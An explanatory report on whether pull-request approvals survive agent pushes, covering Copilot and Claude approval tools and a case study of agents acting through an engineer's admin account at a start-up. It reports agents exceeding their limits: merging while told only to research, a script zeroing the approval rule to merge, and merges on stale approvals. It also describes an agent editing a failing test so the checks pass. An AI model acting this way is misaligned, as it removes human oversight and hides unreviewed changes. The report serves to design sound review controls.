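The rule is least reliable against attackers, because they can adapt to it and so change the chance of harm. If the shop never asks again after a rebase, an attacker will put malicious code in a rebase. Exempting rebases is safe only if software confirms that the approved change is still the same, whatever the author calls the update.

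### Making a second look cheaper

Showing only what has changed since the approval gives the reviewer less to read and may help them notice what is new. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to skim four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to deployment settings. The diffs may have given them something concrete to check, or they may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers haven't tested whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions.

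The comparison has to leave out other people's changes. In one review that Paixao and Maia examined, directly comparing the first and last versions turned up 16 refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that should leave its behaviour the same. Only two came from the author, and a rebase had brought in the other 14. Tools such as range-diff can help spare reviewers that extra reading. Software can also do the tedious work of confirming that a diff hasn't changed since the last approval, which the engineer at Manji's start-up left to agents and automated checks.

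Asking only about risky files takes even less attention, and some teams already sort their reviews this way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some pull requests without review skipped it for 69% of agent-written test changes but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. Skipping test changes can be risky, because a weakened test can let a later fault through. A list of risky files also has to include the files that a deployment script reads, or it will miss the edits Hossen counted.

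Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trade-off for agents, assuming that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. When the gateway prompted only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. An agent could also stay below a payment limit by splitting one payment into many, unless the gateway added them up.

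Teams can also group approval requests. If Anna pushes three corrections in an afternoon, Ben can review their combined effect once, just before the merge, and miss nothing that will reach the main branch. Similarly, a person can approve an agent's plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans, though it doesn't show that they catch more of the dangerous ones.

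However, a plan leaves out the exact commands, so something still has to decide whether each command falls within it. Auto mode's reviewing model makes a similar judgement, and in a test on 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted, it let through 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Grouping requests saves attention but leads to more disputes about what the approval covered.

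A sandbox reduces the expected loss from each change, but not the number of changes. If Anna's agent runs the tests in a sandbox with no passwords or network access, the expected loss is too small to justify the attention a review takes, so the agent doesn't need to ask her before each run.

According to Anthropic, somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Deployments, payments and emails have to leave the sandbox to be useful, so they still need approval before they do. Anna would then see a handful of requests a day instead of hundreds. She would have more time for each, but the testers' results from early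 in their sessions suggest she might still not read them.

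## Whose approval counts when agents write, revise and approve code

A coding agent can push to a pull request after a person has approved it, and another agent can then approve the result. If the person's approval lapses, the team has to decide whether a model may give the next one. In September 2026, GitHub began letting its AI reviewer give approvals that count, and Anthropic released a similar product in November.

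### An agent that watches a pull request for a week

Anthropic's `/ship`, a Claude Code command from November 2026, takes over the work that follows opening a pull request. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the steps. Claude Code commits the programmer's pending changes, pushes them and opens a pull request under the programmer's own name. It reviews the code, unless Anthropic's hosted reviewer has already reviewed that commit, and fixes the problems it considers valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days, or until someone merges or closes it, and works on failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments.

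The command doesn't commit changes to files whose names suggest they contain secrets, or to files that set rules for agents and automated jobs. By default it reads comments only from the programmer, people with write access and Claude's own GitHub app, which makes it harder for a stranger to steer the agent. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that whether the command can merge depends on the programmer's permissions and the branch's rules.

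Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes PR Steward, an agent that does the same follow-up work as `/ship` across a team's pull requests. After every push, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge pull requests. GitHub's Copilot has similar commands, and GitHub's *Manage pull requests* notes that the one for addressing review comments may commit and push.

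### One pull request under the three views

Suppose Anna uses `/ship` for her 50-euro refund limit.

1. On Monday morning, Claude Code opens the pull request, and Ben approves it after lunch.
2. In the evening, Clara merges a new test into the main branch. It makes a refund of 40 euros and expects two signatures.
3. The checks on Anna's pull request run again, and Clara's test fails.
4. To reproduce the failure, Anna's agent merges the main branch into hers and pushes. Her diff stays the same.
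5. At 23:00, the agent edits the test to expect one signature and pushes again. All the checks pass.

The edit may be right, because Clara may have added the test only to record the old rule. But she may instead have added it because the accountants want two signatures on small refunds. The agent can't tell from the code which reason she had, and nobody who knows has seen the edit.

On the first view, Ben's approval lapses at step 4. With GitHub's dismissal setting, it lapses by step 5, because the diff then includes the test. When Ben reviews the pull request again, he sees the edited test and can ask Clara about it. His new approval also satisfies the most-recent-push rule, because the agent pushed as Anna.

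On the second view, the approval survives step 4 and lapses at step 5. Bitbucket's option to keep approvals while the diff stays the same works this way, and Atlassian lists syncing a branch as one of its uses. Ben gets one request instead of two, for the push that changed the diff. He is spared more requests when an agent updates the branch several times a day.

On the third view, Ben's approval covers both pushes. If Anna has set the pull request to merge automatically, the edited test reaches the main branch that night. The usual argument for sticky approval is weak here because it relies on the author making the last corrections and answering for them. Anna hasn't read this correction either, so Ben would be trusting her agent to know the shop's rules.

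Even a careful reviewer can also approve a pull request without seeing its latest commits. Atlassian's issue-tracker entry *Improve PR approval functionality on the UI and REST API* reports that reviewers are likely to miss commits that arrive while they are approving, and that Bitbucket keeps the approval by default. This will presumably happen more often with agents that push at any hour. A code-hosting site could prevent it by accepting an approval only if the revision on the reviewer's screen is still the latest.

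### Approvals from Copilot

Ben could leave the second review to a model. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. Copilot can also submit an approval that does count, but only if an administrator turns on that feature, which is off by default.

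An enterprise can keep the option off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to individual projects. A project's administrators can also limit the file paths Copilot may approve. The shop might allow it to approve documentation and tests but not refund settings. Copilot could then still approve changes like the agent's questionable edit in step 5, which was to a test.

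If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval "just like a human reviewer's", and the team can ask Copilot for a new one. GitHub dismisses a person's approval only if the project has turned that setting on, so Copilot's approval may well remain when the setting is off. GitHub didn't address that case in its announcement.

Copilot also resolves its own review comments. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), it does this during its next review if a later commit has addressed them. An agent can therefore write a change, receive Copilot's comments, push a fix and get Copilot's approval without a person reading any of it. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says the list of reviewers shows Copilot's approval alongside those from people with write access, so a colleague has to check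 who approved the change as well as how many approvals it has.

Other AI reviewers work in a similar way. CodeAnt, which sells an AI reviewer, says that GitHub dismisses the reviewer's approval after a new commit and the review cycle restarts. CodeRabbit's *Request changes workflow* warns that turning off its automatic approvals doesn't remove those already on open pull requests, so the team has to dismiss any that should no longer count. The team would be dismissing them because it has stopped trusting the reviewer, not because the code has changed.

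### Claude Approvals and its seats

Claude Approvals, in beta since November 2026, is a check that reports who still has to approve a pull request. The team writes a policy file with rules for different parts of the project, each setting how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives the example of requiring two people for billing code, but only one for test data once Claude's Code Review has passed. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's judgement of how risky the change is. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. The check reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to itself.

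Anthropic calls the required people "seats", and the author can fill one. With `seats: 2`, one other person has to approve, but with `seats: 1` the author may be enough. Anthropic lists several other ways a change can merge without a second person:

- The team hasn't made the check a requirement in GitHub, or is running it in observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide but normally blocks nothing.
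- The policy sets `seats: 0` and a bot wrote the pull request, so there may not even be a first person.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's approval counts as that one.
- A rule lets Claude approve without requiring Code Review to pass. Such a rule doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

These cases can combine. Suppose the shop sets `seats: 1`, lets Claude approve, and requires one approval on GitHub. Anna fills the seat and Claude's approval satisfies GitHub, so the pull request meets both requirements even though Ben and Clara may not know it exists.

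Anthropic's outline describes a check that reads the policy, finds the rules that apply and counts approvals, but it doesn't specify whether an approval still counts after a new push. Pogorelec reports that the tools work with a project's existing branch protection, so a team can also turn on GitHub's dismissal setting. The team can test this in observe mode by approving a trial pull request, pushing another commit and seeing whether the check asks for approval again.

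Claude's review may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Set up code review for Claude Code* says a team can run the review either once, when someone opens the pull request, or after every push. If it runs only once, later commits don't trigger another review. A team that lets Claude approve code should therefore run the review after every push.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports using a policy file but criticises Anthropic's permissive starter policy for not protecting the files that steer agents. A change to those files can affect every agent that later works on the project. Mawer recommends letting a model's risk judgement add reviewers but never remove them. That seems right, because a mistaken judgement then leads to an unnecessary review, whereas one that removed reviewers could let a dangerous change through unread.

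### Agents behind a person's account at Bashi AI

Copilot's approval appears under Copilot's name, but if an agent uses a person's login, its approval looks exactly like that person's. Manji, who counted the dismissed approvals discussed in the previous section, also measured how often this happened at the same London start-up, Bashi AI, which has a three-person engineering team.

Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel through one GitHub account. One session reviewed the other engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals from that account. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data, and planned to use approvals by someone other than a pull request's author as evidence that it controlled changes.

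The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. For each one, a program checked whether someone other than the author had approved the last commit, and whether the required tests had passed on that commit before the merge. Manji then searched saved transcripts of the agents' sessions for commands that approved or merged pull requests, and matched those commands with GitHub's records. Of 30 matches checked by hand, 29 were correct.

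From 3 October, the approval rule applied to everyone without interruption. The team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch in that period, not counting a bot's routine updates, and all of them passed the program's check. The table shows whose approval they relied on.

| Account that approved | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's account, used by agents | 185 |
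| An engineer's | An engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

In the 71 merges (27%) covered by the last two rows, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. The other 192 merges may not have had purely human reviews either. One engineer used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked their findings and decided what to post.

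None of the 71 approvals was stale, because each named the exact commit that the team merged. An approval tied to a revision shows what an account approved, but not whether a person made the decision.

### What else the agents could do with that account

The lead's account had administrator rights, so the agents could change the approval rule as well as satisfy it. On 29 September, before the uninterrupted period began, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. The company wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October but backed only three with a technical mechanism.

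On 14 October, an agent combined a stack of eight pull requests, all approved by an engineer. It merged the upper seven one after another in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so the agent merged six of the seven on stale approvals, before the tests on their new commits had started. The tests later passed. GitHub allowed the merges because the team protected only its main and production branches.

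The gate worked when the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, reached the main branch. GitHub dismissed the old approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new revision, and the tests passed before the merge. But approving eight small changes separately is different from approving them all together, and we can't tell from the record how closely the engineer read the combined version.

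Conditional approvals caused another problem. An engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The lead's account merged both without the fix, because a gate counts approvals without checking the accompanying text. Manji recommends putting any condition in a request for changes instead.

### How far the study's lessons reach

The 27% figure describes one company over two weeks. Manji directed the agents, wrote the study with Claude's help and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. The transcripts came only from the lead's computer, so they can't show whether agents submitted the engineers' approvals, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The more general finding doesn't depend on the percentage: any team whose agents use people's accounts will have a record that can't distinguish the agents' actions from the people's.

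Manji mainly recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people give approvals that count. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an agent to submit reviews. The team therefore has to list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Charlie Labs, which documents its own coding agent, gives the same advice and adds that agents should have no administrator or bypass rights. Ben's credentials need protection too, because an agent that could still use his login would defeat these safeguards.

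The evidence for a merge should also identify the merged revision. On 1 October, Bashi AI's merge script read pull requests' summary status instead of the result of the required test on their last commits, and recorded four merges as passing when they hadn't passed. Manji suggests running the study's program on a schedule and reporting each branch separately, since one figure for the whole project could hide merges like those in the stack. Bashi AI had tried few of these measures. Three days after the study period ended, its agents were still using the lead's account.

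### Approving work you asked an agent to write

Separate accounts create another problem because they can let people approve changes they requested. Anna can't approve a pull request that `/ship` opened in her name, because GitHub counts her as its author. But if she requests the same change through Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that works from chat channels, Claude opens the pull request under its own GitHub identity, as Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* explains. GitHub doesn't count Anna as the author of that pull request, so its author rule alone wouldn't stop her from approving it.

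GitHub has closed this gap for its own coding agent. According to GitHub's October 2026 documentation, which Manji cites, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work doesn't count towards the required reviews, so Ben or Clara would have to approve it. Anna's review is still useful, perhaps more so than if she had written the code herself, but she chose what to build and may overlook a mistake in the request, which is the kind of mistake a two-person rule is meant to catch. Teams that use other agents need their own equivalent rule.

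The requester rule leaves open whether Copilot may approve code that Copilot wrote. GitHub listed no exception for such code when it announced Copilot's approvals. Unless another rule excludes Copilot's approval, a project that requires one approval could accept it and reject Anna's approval.

### When a model gives the fresh approval

The main argument for letting a model approve again is that it reduces delay. Smith (2026) argues in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that developers can now generate code far faster than their teams can review it, so the queue of pull requests has become the constraint. If an agent pushes a fix at 23:00, a model can review it within minutes, but Ben won't see it until morning. As the last section showed, he might then approve it without reading much of it.

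Some teams already deliberately limit human review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes aiming for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (merged changes that somebody later undoes). Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* proposes reserving human review for regulated and critical code. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

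Those figures suggest that a team can speed up without more visible failures, but they provide little evidence about approval by a model. Claude's review was only one layer of the process, and Manji, citing a March 2026 Anthropic post, says that the company's review agents commented on its internal pull requests but didn't approve them. A falling revert rate also counts only the faults that somebody noticed and undid. If the shop quietly stops requiring two signatures on small refunds, for example, months may pass before anyone complains.

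The objection is that no person may have seen the final revision. SLSA's highest level requires two trusted people to agree to it, so a model's approval wouldn't replace Ben's. A person's review is also useful in practice. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. Deciding whether small refunds need two signatures also requires looking outside the diff. A model could run every test on Anna's branch and still miss the problem, because the agent has already changed the test that would have caught it. If the same model wrote the fix, it may also repeat its own mistake.

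A team can use both kinds of review. Copilot can review every push and catch ordinary bugs overnight, while a code-owner rule that lists only people blocks the merge until one of them approves the new diff. In Anna's case, this would delay the merge until the next morning, when Ben would have one edited test to read. For a corrected sentence in the documentation, the shop could reasonably let Copilot's approval be enough, since an error there is easy to reverse. Anthropic's published example was a documentation fix that merged the same evening, though a documentation reviewer had approved even that change.
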